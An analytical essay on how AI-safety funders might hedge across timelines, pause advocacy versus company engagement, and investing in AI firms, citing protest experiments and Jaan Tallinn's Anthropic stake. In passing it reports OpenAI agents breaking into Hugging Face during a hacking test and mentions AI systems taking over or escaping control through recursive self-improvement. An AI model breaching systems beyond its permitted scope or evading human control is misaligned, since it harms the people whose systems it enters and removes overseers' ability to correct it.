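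Two of these considerations are the same argument applied to different estimates of the danger. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. An optimist thinks catastrophe is 40% likely if AI arrives early and 5% likely if it arrives late, while a pessimist thinks it is 98% and 70% likely. Delaney mentions a model in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, so extra effort changes little when success or failure is nearly certain. In this model, the effect of a little extra effort is proportional to the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the chance of avoiding it. After weighting by how likely each case is, the relative value of extra work is about 0.048 for early arrival and 0.038 for late arrival by the optimist's estimates, and about 0.004 and 0.168 by the pessimist's. The optimist should therefore lean slightly towards early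 arrival and the pessimist should work almost entirely on late arrival, even though they agree about timelines.

Delaney thinks the reasons for shorter timelines are a bit stronger and suggests acting on the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date falls between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's distribution, and between 2039 and 2050 on the median expert's figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across every possible date. A foundation that aimed all its grants at its own 30th percentile would have no hedge against AI arriving earlier or later. Delaney also says that people should specialise in different timelines even if they agree on the forecast.

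### Doing the urgent work first

A funder could pay for short-timeline work now instead of hedging, then pay for long-timeline work later if AI has not arrived by then. Delaney's point about switching supports this plan. If AI comes soon, the urgent work can only be done now, and if it comes late, the funder will have years to do everything else. On this view, hedging wastes money by funding the slow work earlier than necessary.

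Whether to fund short-timeline work first depends on how much value long-timeline work loses by waiting. Suppose a short-timeline grant and a long-timeline grant would each do the same amount of good on the timeline that suits them, and that postponing the long-timeline grant loses a share *d* of its value. If the chance of early arrival is *p*, making the short-timeline grant now gains *p*. Making the long-timeline grant now gains (1 − *p*)*d*, because the funder could have made it later and kept the rest of its value. The short-timeline grant should therefore come first if *p* is greater than *d*/(1 + *d*).

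| Value that the slow work loses by waiting | Chance of early arrival above which urgent work should come first |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

The plan is clearly right for work that a funder can buy just as well in five years, such as a survey of existing laws, even if early arrival is unlikely. The case for it is much weaker for work that has to happen in sequence, an exception that Delaney accepts. For example, a programme might double its number of trained researchers every five years because each one trains another. If it started in 2032 instead of 2027, it would have half as many researchers at every later date. Extra money in 2032 could not make up the difference, because the programme would need twice as many experienced people for the first round of training.

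Waiting is riskier than the field's growth makes it look, because that growth comes largely from recruiting, training and fundraising, which are themselves slow work. Taylor and MacAskill report that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Nine more years of such growth would give it between 2.4 and 7.5 times its present resources, and later funders might then easily afford whatever today's funders postpone. But if everyone postpones recruiting, training and fundraising, the larger budget may not be there.

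The plan can also mislead funders who reapply it every year. Suppose the chance that AI arrives within the next five years is always 20%, and the slow work loses 20% of its value with each five-year delay. The 20% chance is above the threshold of about 17%, so the funder pays for urgent work and plans to pay for the slow work later. If AI has not arrived five years later, the same calculation gives the same result. The slow work never starts, so the funder was wrong to count most of its value as safe. The funder should have compared a 20% chance that the urgent work would matter with an 80% chance that the slow work would.

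Ord fell into something like this trap. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought there was no time for another book, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A funder can avoid the trap by deciding in advance what would trigger the change, such as a date or a forecast, or by reserving a share of every year's budget for work that must start early. The reserve could be small at present. If the chance of early arrival is 35%, slow work deserves money now only if it would lose more than about 54% of its value by waiting. If the chance is 65%, even slow work that cannot wait at all has to do almost twice as much good as the urgent work to deserve money now.

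### What it costs to be wrong

A grant for the wrong timeline is mostly just wasted, as when companies outgrow a safeguard or a student finishes a doctorate too late. Hedging was much weaker in some earlier examples because a grant on the wrong side did nearly as much harm as a grant on the right side did good. The main cost of hedging on timelines is therefore the good that the same money would have done on the right side. If each side gets equal grants and returns are constant, half the budget achieves little whichever answer is right. Both sides also need the same scarce people, so a researcher who spends this year training students can't spend it working on next year's models.

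Public claims about dates can do more damage. Ord points out that many people treat a named year as a deadline, even when the forecaster meant it as a median or an illustration. He expects some people to do this when 2027 ends, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. If AI develops slowly, the people who warned about it may have lost influence by 2035, when long-term work in government and universities should be producing results.

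An example with invented numbers shows how large that loss must be to outweigh the campaign's benefit. Suppose a public campaign warning of AI in 2027 does 10 units of good if AI comes that soon, and long-timeline political work does 10 units if AI doesn't. If the chance of early arrival is 30%, the campaign is worth 3 units on average and the political work is worth 7. The campaign then does net harm on average if being wrong would destroy more than 43% of the political work's value. For a funder who puts the chance at 10%, a loss of just over 11% is enough.

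This problem affects the warnings far more than the preparations. Campaigners can reduce it by giving a range of dates, as Kokotajlo does when he publishes his full distribution, though a range makes a weaker slogan. Engineers who write safeguards for next year's models can avoid it almost entirely, because they don't have to persuade the public of any date.

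## Pause advocacy alongside engagement with AI companies

Work suited to short AI timelines and work suited to long ones compete mainly for money and staff. Pause advocacy and company engagement compete for those too, but each can also affect the other's chance of success, because both try to influence the same few companies and the same lawmakers.

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Thousands of people signed it. The letter prompted discussion of regulation and safety audits but did not bring about a pause, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a catalogue of campaigns against AI developers. Groups such as PauseAI have since organised protests, and a few activists have gone on hunger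 strike. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, demanded that Anthropic stop developing AGI until safety measures and regulation were in place. People who favour engagement are more likely to take a job at a company like Anthropic, test its models or advise it on safeguards.

### What each approach bets on

Engaging with AI companies works only if their leaders change their plans when people they work with warn them of a danger. Companies' record on this is mixed. In June 2018, after employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew a contract with the US military and then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons, but it dropped that rule in 2025. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* also describes a contract that forbids the companies involved from halting service because of a boycott, which limits what their own staff can later persuade them to do.

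Pause advocacy is worth most if leaders ignore such warnings, so the two approaches have opposite exposure to this crux.

The difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, also affects the two approaches in opposite ways, but only over part of the range. If researchers with access to the best models could solve alignment in a few years, engagement might be enough and a halt would add little. If it will take them decades, companies will probably build dangerous systems first, and a halt could give researchers the time they need. Both approaches achieve little at the extremes. If alignment is very easy, companies will solve it for commercial reasons without help from donors, and if it is hard enough, no halt that voters would tolerate could last long enough to solve it.

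Pause advocacy also depends on whether governments can enforce a halt. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, argues that they can't. Every government and every AI firm would have to comply, and each would have "a strong incentive to defect" because of the military and business advantages of leading in AI. Even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, nobody could force a large country to stop. If this is right, the pause campaign fails, but engagement with AI companies works about as well as it would otherwise.

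| Crux | Company engagement does better if | Pause advocacy does better if | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do company leaders act on warnings from people they work with? | They do | They don't | Opposite |
| How hard is alignment? | A few years of research would be enough | It needs much more time | Opposite, except at the extremes |
| Can governments enforce a halt? | Makes little difference | They can | Only pause advocacy has much |
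| Will the leading developers stay where grantees have influence? | They will | They will | Same |
| Is there time to change a company or a law? | There is | There is | Same |
| Is advanced AI dangerous enough to need either? | It is | It is | Same |

Funding both approaches does not protect against the last three risks in the table. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, but that campaign took two decades to end the slave trade and another three to abolish slavery. If AI arrived in 2028, a pause campaign that took as long would be too late, and so would a company safety programme.

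The enforcement crux can also make hedging worse than funding two projects of the same kind. In the earlier two-project example, each project suited one answer to a single crux, so one of them always had a 50% chance of success. Now suppose an engagement project has a 50% chance only if insiders can steer the companies, which is 60% likely, and a pause project has a 50% chance only if governments can enforce a halt, which is 40% likely. If these conditions are independent, funding one project of each kind gives a 44% chance of at least one success, compared with 45% for two engagement projects. The hedge does slightly worse because there is a 24% chance that neither condition holds. It does better only if the chance that governments can enforce a halt is above about 43%.

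A funder who is confident that insiders can't steer the companies has therefore not yet shown that a pause campaign would work.

### Why advocates distrust engagement

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, says climate campaigning taught him that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative". He objects that some people in AI safety see certain companies as "good guys" when all the leading developers are in the same dangerous race.

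Some critics accuse AI companies of "safetywashing", which means using safety work to look responsible while building more powerful models as fast as before. If they are right, engagement can do harm even when the research is excellent, because a senator who hears that respected experts are helping a company may see less need for a law.

Many advocates also doubt that the research will be finished in time. Suppose a donor's best guess is that making advanced AI safe would take $100 billion of research, and that everyone together will spend $1 billion. Another dollar for research then probably won't matter, because it makes a difference only if the total ends up close to what is needed. Both guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the total could still end up close, but that may be unlikely enough that political work looks better. A donor who thinks researchers have an even chance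 of succeeding without government help could reasonably favor research instead.

Advocates also think a halt is easier to enforce than the Internet Governance Project suggests. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, so governments could restrict the supply. Treaties have also limited nuclear weapons despite strong distrust between their signatories. The Internet Governance Project replies that an effective halt would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Even a sympathetic funder might worry that governments would keep those powers after researchers had solved the problem.

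De Simone says a pause is broadly popular with the American public. Transformer cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72% of British respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Some of those respondents may want rules so that companies can keep building.

### Why engagers fear an early campaign

People who work from the inside can point to results. Transformer lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British AI Security Institute's tests of companies' models, and the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. Researchers inside the companies have also secured significant computing power for alignment work. But President Trump rescinded the executive order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken its act. Pause advocates can cite these setbacks as proof that quiet influence achieves little, though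 a later president could lift a halt just as easily.

Supporters of engagement also argue that researchers need the most capable models to learn how such models go wrong, and that if careful companies stop, careless ones will take the lead. Critics reply that researchers could learn nearly as much from somewhat weaker models, and that companies building powerful models for the sake of safety have done much to speed up the race.

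A pause campaign could also make later, better proposals harder to pass. It might demand something too vague for any agency to check, and if it fails, it leaves behind politicians who have publicly opposed AI regulation and lobbyists who know how to defeat it. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, has warned that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". He expects simplistic messages to dominate such a movement and confuse the policy debate. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that groups opposed to AI for other reasons would outnumber the people who understand the risk. He cites the dispute over how much water data centres use.

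The backlash may come with or without pause advocacy. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who don't. It is hard to blame this on pause campaigners, because investors have reason to fight any rule that costs them money, including the modest ones insiders prefer. De Simone himself is determined to avoid the kind of political polarisation that climate change has produced in the United States.

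The risk of backlash matters more if timelines are long. A campaign that fails in 2027 and spoils a better one in 2032 does a lot of harm if AI arrives in 2038, but hardly any if it arrives in 2029. A funder who expects short timelines therefore has less reason to wait for a better proposal.

### How one approach changes the other's chances

A pause campaign can hurt engagement most directly by making AI companies less willing to give outside researchers access. Researchers who test an unreleased model often learn things the company wants to keep secret. A manager who discovers that the researchers' funder also pays for protests outside the company's offices may not invite them again. Transformer reports that OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat purportedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence,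 but after such a threat a company's security staff may treat all its critics alike.

Engagement with AI companies can hurt a pause campaign by making the companies look responsible. It can also draw staff away from the campaign, though probably not many protesters. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has said that its protests are often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Researchers who would never have protested can work on engagement without making the protests smaller. Competition is more serious for people who can explain both the technology and a draft bill to a legislator, since there are few of them and both sides need them.

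Lawmakers may also hear contradictory requests. If one group asks a congressional aide for a halt and another asks for mandatory testing, the aide may decide that the experts disagree and do nothing. Or a company's lobbyist may cite the milder bill as a reason to reject the stronger one. Funders can reduce this problem by looking for compatible requests. For example, both groups could support a bill that requires companies to test their models and stop training any that fail.

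Outside pressure can also strengthen insiders. A head of safety who wants to delay a release has a better argument if directors fear the alternative is a law. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, may have helped other campaigners in this way. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said it had not achieved its goals. But Transformer reports that the research group Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. More moderate groups then made progress, and policy changed.

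In September 2026, some people argued that much engagement achieves less than it seems to because companies adjust their own spending. A developer has commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, such as protecting its brand and avoiding lawsuits. It will keep paying until another dollar spent on safety benefits it no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a foundation pays for work the company would have done anyway, the company can spend the savings on capabilities.

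The argument has been stronger since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Companies now have more commercial reason to prevent such incidents, so donors are more likely to be paying for work that would have happened anyway.

Suppose again that engagement and pause projects suit opposite answers to one crux. If the companies would have done most of the engagement project's work themselves, the grant raises the project's chance of success by less than 50 percentage points. If the increase is less than about 17 points, the funder should back two pause projects instead of hedging.

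The second part of the argument concerns political support. Visible accidents alarm voters and governments, who then demand more safety work, but the alarm fades as that work prevents further accidents. A grant that prevents small, visible accidents could therefore weaken support for a halt while leaving the largest dangers in place. Funders who accept this argument would prefer research on problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve, or on ways for countries to check that others obey a treaty.

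The second part is harder to act on. Accidents hurt people, and nobody can ensure that the next one will be large enough to alarm governments but small enough to contain. Restraints would become essential once AI systems could take over without them, and developers might not recognise when that happened. Safety work varies too, and a researcher who worries about catastrophe may look for dangers that a brand manager would ignore. Companies can also respond to a pause campaign by spending more on lobbyists, but this would cost them money, whereas a foundation that funds their safety work saves them money.

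### How much interference a hedge can survive

If A in the original two-project example means that insiders can steer the companies, two engagement projects have a 45% chance of at least one success, while one engagement project and one pause project have a 50% chance. If funding both kinds lowers each project's chance from 50% to 45%, the pair's chance also falls to 45%, so the hedge is no better than funding two engagement projects.

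The hedge remains worthwhile if the engagement project alone loses up to about 8 percentage points, because its success depends on an answer that is 60% likely (0.05/0.6 ≈ 0.083). The pause project alone can lose up to 12.5 points, because the answer that suits it is only 40% likely (0.05/0.4 = 0.125).

| Chance that insiders can steer the companies | What the hedge gains without interference | Most that both projects can lose | Most that engagement alone can lose | Most that the pause project alone can lose |
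|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 12.5 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| 60% | 5 points | 5 points | 8.3 points | 12.5 points |
| 65% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 3.6 points |

An evenly divided funder can therefore tolerate a lot of interference, while one who is 65% confident in engagement can tolerate hardly any. A larger budget doesn't make the hedge much safer. In the earlier example of 100 projects with a 1% chance each, the gain from the best split disappears if interference lowers every project's chance by about 9%, to 0.91%.

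The pause campaign can also help the engagement project. If it raises that project's chance of success from 50% to 60%, the hedge's overall chance rises to 56%. A funder who is 70% confident that insiders can steer the companies would normally fund two engagement projects, but should hedge if a campaign would raise the engagement project's chance of success by about 4 points.

Only the interference that a funder's own grants cause counts towards these limits. Other donors already pay for protests, and if those protests have made a company stop talking to outside researchers, one more small grant will make little difference. A foundation that doubled a small movement's budget could have a much larger effect, good or bad.

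### What experiments on protest have found

Few studies have directly measured how pause campaigns affect engagement with AI companies, but sociologists have for decades studied the similar question of how a more radical group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. This change is called a radical flank effect, and it can be positive or negative.

Much of this research goes back to the sociologist Herbert Haines's work on civil rights. His *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* argues that the growth of Black radicalism helped mainstream organisations. Haines compared the outside income of seven groups from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, while SNCC and the Congress of Racial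 Equality generally received less after 1965. The US Congress also met several of the moderates' old demands in the 1960s, when many Black Americans were losing patience with gradual change.

Morgan (1990) points out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46% of the income data is estimated or missing. Haines also gives the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers an important role in his account, but neither is among the seven groups. Even complete figures would not show why people gave. Donors in the 1960s saw radical groups grow, but they also saw police attack peaceful marchers, and either could have moved them to support the moderates.

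Experiments can separate these causes. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one on climate with 1,656. Participants first read about a group that used either peaceful or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group blocked traffic and poured animals' blood on delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, it damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

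| Average rating | First group used peaceful tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group, animal rights (7-point scale) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the moderate group, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate group, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate group, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

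The moderate group gained support in both experiments, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. The moderate group probably gained by contrast, since participants who read about radical tactics saw it as less extreme and identified with it more. Support for wider goals, such as climate policies, did not fall.

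Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's demands. Some participants read about a climate group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and others read about one that wanted to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years. The more radical demand reduced support for the first group but had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

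Social Change Lab looked for the same effect during a real protest. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

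The study had no control group, and a United Nations climate conference took place at the same time. Based on the survey's figures, the protest seems to explain only part of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil grew by 0.21 points, and each point of growth was associated with a 0.09-point increase in support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying these gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise. Greater awareness was also associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could easily be chance. There were signs that support for climate policies fell among people who already disliked Friends of the Earth and rose among those who liked it.

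A much larger experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit to moderates. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens one of several protests, from a peaceful march to damaged infrastructure, or no protest. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the drop was larger for more extreme protests. The sample should have been large enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the American experiments.

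Other studies also disagree. In an experiment described in Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, 485 British participants read a fake newspaper article about a protest over the environmental impact of animal products. Adding a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In a second study by the same researchers, the only effect of adding one was to reduce support for the radicals. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on a study suggesting that extreme climate protests make people dislike the groups behind them but may leave the public more worried about climate change. In Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, British adults read real news from a random sample of 100 articles about disruptive protests, and the preliminary effects on their environmental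 attitudes were mostly positive.

These studies give a funder little basis for predicting a positive or a negative effect on moderate groups. Their findings are much more consistent for the radical group, which usually loses support. A foundation that funds disruptive protest to help its other grantees should expect the protesters to become less popular.

### Whether this applies to AI, and to a single funder

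After the first protests against AI risk in 2023, *Go Mobilize* found no significant research on whether such protests work and turned to the European campaigns against genetically modified food in the late 1990s. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concludes that politicising AI reduces the potential to mobilise people. The experiment mainly concerned AI's effect on jobs and the economy, and it did not test whether a radical group changes support for a moderate one. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that making AI more political will bring more people to protests. Social Change Lab has since set up a project to test messages about AI risk by experiment, described in its *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

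Pause groups also differ from the radical groups in the experiments. They make a radical demand but mostly use moderate tactics, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. In Simpson and colleagues' work, it was radical tactics that helped the moderates. If the same is true for AI, a lawful pause campaign will do little to make company researchers look reasonable by comparison. To get that benefit, a foundation would have to fund the kind of protest that most foundations, and PauseAI itself, reject.

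Another limitation is that the experiments measured how members of the public felt about a campaign group. Public opinion matters more for the pause campaign, which needs votes, than for an engagement project, which depends more on whether a few executives will share information and change their plans. Those executives may resent a protest even if it doesn't affect public opinion.

A shared funder could make any positive effect smaller. Simpson and colleagues expect the effect to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the radical and moderate groups are one group. A company's lobbyists could easily make that case if the same foundation appeared in both groups' accounts. The funder's own reputation might also suffer.

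Funding both groups can also change what the radical one does. In June 1963, Stephen Currier, president of the Taconic Foundation, invited business leaders and foundations to a fundraising breakfast in New York for the civil rights movement. The leading organisations, ranging from the National Urban League to SNCC, then formed the Council for United Civil Rights Leadership, with Currier as co-chairman, to divide large gifts among themselves. In the first round, the Council gave $125,000 each to the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and $15,000 to SNCC, under 3% of the $565,000 total.

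The Council helped arrange the March on Washington that August and announced that the march would not involve civil disobedience. That autumn, artists and writers proposed a boycott of Christmas shopping. Martin Luther King Jr. and his organisation at first supported the boycott, but the Council opposed it and King withdrew his support. Malcolm X said that white donors had created the Council to take over what had begun as a revolutionary march.

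His account gives the donors a single purpose, but they had several, including ending a damaging fight over money, and the march became one of the movement's best-known successes. Still, the risk he identified applies to AI. A pause group that depends on a foundation with friends inside AI companies may drop its most confrontational plans without anyone asking it to. The foundation would then believe it had a hedge while both its grantees moved towards the same position. The foundation could reduce this risk by giving the pause group several years of unrestricted money, or by leaving pause advocacy to donors who have no ties to the companies.

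### When a company asks for the option to pause

The goals of pause advocates and AI companies can overlap. The Internet Governance Project reports that on 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a statement in favour of creating an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models. Anthropic was mainly concerned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, might make it harder for people to stay in control. It said that effectively slowing development would probably be good if it were possible, but that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure.

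The statement makes the crux about steering companies harder to define. Suppose a company's leaders sincerely want to slow down but won't do it alone. Insiders have then changed the leaders' beliefs without changing what the company builds. An engagement project would need something like a pause campaign to succeed, because only governments can make the company's competitors slow down too. The two approaches would no longer be a hedge over that crux, since both would depend on whether governments can enforce a halt. They would be closer to the row in the earlier table of successes where both are necessary, and one project of each kind is worth having only because each supplies what the other lacks.

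A sceptic could reply that a company risks little by supporting a pause it expects never to happen. Anthropic promised, as its next step, to do research and help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. The Internet Governance Project thinks this misses the main obstacle. It once tried to help set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and concluded that people knew what such a body should do but could not get rival countries to commit to it. A funder could test the company's sincerity by watching whether it lobbies for binding limits on its own models, which would have some downside for the company even if the limits never became law.

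Two days before Anthropic's statement, the Trump administration issued an executive order telling agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough to need review. Developers of those models can give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and a pause advocate could fairly call it much too weak. But any government that wanted to enforce a halt would also need a way to decide which models it covered, so engagement that improves this process could help a later pause campaign.

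It could also do the reverse. The Internet Governance Project warns that Anthropic's account of AI's dangers reinforces an American tendency to treat AI as a weapon in the rivalry with China. A government that thinks this way may learn from the tests which models are the most dangerous and decide it needs them before China does.

Research on verifying a halt is a better candidate for work that helps whether or not insiders can steer the companies. A company that insiders have steered towards a halt needs proof that its rivals have stopped, and a government needs the same proof to enforce a law or treaty if insiders can't steer the companies. Like the pause campaign, this research depends on governments, and it achieves nothing if the large powers refuse to make an agreement. But it should interfere less with the rest of the portfolio, because a researcher who works out how to monitor data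 centres does not have to call any company irresponsible or vouch for its good intentions.

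## Owning AI companies while funding work to restrain them

Donors can also back both sides by owning shares in an AI company while funding work to restrain it. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has done this for years. He was an early investor and board member at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and he funds AI safety grants, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

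### The plan that failed

Tallinn's first reason for investing was to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. If a company takes money from an investor who worries about safety, it needs less from investors who don't. Investing also gives the worried investor access to the company's leaders. Tallinn told an Estonian newspaper that he invested in AI companies to be present and talk to people, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. At Anthropic, he argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted, instead of taking one himself.

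He was glad to see a company that put safety first, but he also thought from the start that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race.

Jaan Tallinn had bet that people with access to AI companies could steer them, but in 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed the pause letter, and he complained that people who were worried in private avoided doing anything about it in public. Anthropic replied that its policy was not to sign petitions. One unsigned letter is weak evidence that investors have no influence, and Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals. But he had come to believe that the race was moving too fast for even a careful company to keep AI under control, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

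### Why he kept investing

Tallinn later gave a different defence in an online discussion with critics. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He was open to changing it, but said any better policy would have to allow for three things.

The first is that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that if he had refused, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the beginning, perhaps on better terms for the company. He also said that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is more needed if AI advances faster.

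The claim about founders is meant to show that his investments did little harm. The other two claims are an argument for mission hedging, which means investing in assets that rise in value when a donor's cause needs more money. If AI advances quickly, AI shares will probably do well, and the donor will have more to spend on making AI safe.

Suppose a donor has $100 million to invest for ten years, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. The donor can buy a broad stock fund or put everything into AI companies. The invented numbers below give both investments the same average return.

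| | AI advances fast | AI advances slowly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each $1 million | 3 units | 1 unit | |
| Value of the broad fund | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| Value of the AI shares | $200 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| Good done with the broad fund | 360 units | 120 units | 240 units |
| Good done with the AI shares | 600 units | 40 units | 320 units |

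Investing in the AI shares does a third more good than investing in the broad fund, with the same average amount of money, because more of the money arrives when each dollar does more good. The shares would still do as much good as the fund if they either grew to only $150 million or shrank to $30 million, an average of $90 million. A mission hedger can therefore accept a lower return than other investors would.

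Unlike a hedge between two grants, mission hedging makes the donor's results vary more. The good done ranges from 40 to 600 units with the AI shares, compared with 120 to 360 with the broad fund. Mission hedging is a hedge only in the sense that the money grows when the cause is in more trouble.

If returns to giving diminish, the donor should usually hold both AI shares and the broad fund. If returns are logarithmic and money is still three times as useful in the fast world, the best mix is 75% AI shares and 25% broad fund. The donor then has $180 million if AI advances fast and $60 million if it doesn't, a three-to-one ratio that matches the difference in usefulness. If money were equally useful in both worlds, the best mix would include no AI shares.

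Mission hedging explains Tallinn's first investment in Anthropic less well than it explains why he kept to his policy. People familiar with that investment told CNBC he did not expect a profit, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. If so, he invested in 2021 mainly to gain influence, and the money he now defends as a way to fund safety work was a surprise.

Jaan Tallinn's fortune was €474 million in a 2024 ranking, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). On Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026, the same newspaper's *Anthropicu aktsia avanes 30% tõusuga* (2026) put it at about €17.9 billion. CzechCrunch, citing Forbes, reports that he invested about $60 million in Anthropic and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offering price, about 260 times as much. These are estimates, since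 Tallinn's exact stake is not public.

### Volatility, and money that arrives too late

AI shares are more volatile than a broad fund, and volatility slows compounding. An investment's long-run growth rate is roughly its average annual return minus half its variance. Suppose a broad fund and an AI portfolio both return 6.1% a year on average, but the fund's standard deviation is 15% and the AI portfolio's is 30%. The fund then grows at about 5% a year and the AI portfolio at about 1.6%. After ten years, the median outcome for $100 million is about $165 million in the fund and $118 million in AI shares. The average outcome is the same for both, so, as in the earlier example of two stocks, the higher volatility is a disadvantage only if returns to giving diminish.

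Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November 2026 and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. If Forbes is right about Tallinn's stake, its value rose from about $13.9 billion to $23 billion in those eight days.

A more serious problem is that a donor may be unable to sell in time. Tallinn concedes that this is a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy of investing in start-ups "does not work too well" if timelines are very short. One critic in the discussion noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but that its evaluators still could not make all the grants they wanted to. Tallinn attributed the limits on his giving partly to illiquidity and partly to cryptocurrency prices, and said that those totals left out about half of his giving.

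The public offering has not solved the problem yet. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that shareholders with more than 0.5% of Anthropic cannot sell until the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, or until 365 days have passed. Forbes estimates that Tallinn owns 1.15%, so he might not be able to sell until November 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI is about as likely as not to outdo top experts before 2028. If it does, much of the money could arrive only weeks before it is too late to use it, or after.

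In the example above, suppose the donor can sell the AI shares in time in only half of the fast worlds. The shares' average value then drops from 320 units to 170, below the broad fund's 240. The AI shares are better only if the donor has more than about a 73% chance of selling in time, given fast progress. Donors who hold shares in listed companies, such as Google's parent, Alphabet, avoid most of this problem because they can usually sell in a day.

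### Whether the investment helped cause the danger

Mission hedging assumes that the investor profits from fast progress without causing it. Suppose fast progress is 10,000 units worse for the world than slow progress, a modest figure if it could lead to catastrophe. The AI shares' 80-unit advantage then disappears if buying them raises the chance of fast progress by about 0.85 percentage points. Someone who buys a few Alphabet shares from another investor will not raise it nearly that much, but someone who leads a start-up's first large funding round might. Tallinn's defence therefore depends heavily on his claim that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere.

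He is probably right about the money, since venture capitalists were already funding other companies started by former OpenAI staff. But he allows that having investors known to care about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. He also believes its founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. Both points suggest he and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also invested in 2021, offered something venture capitalists could not. That could have made Anthropic safer, but also a stronger competitor.

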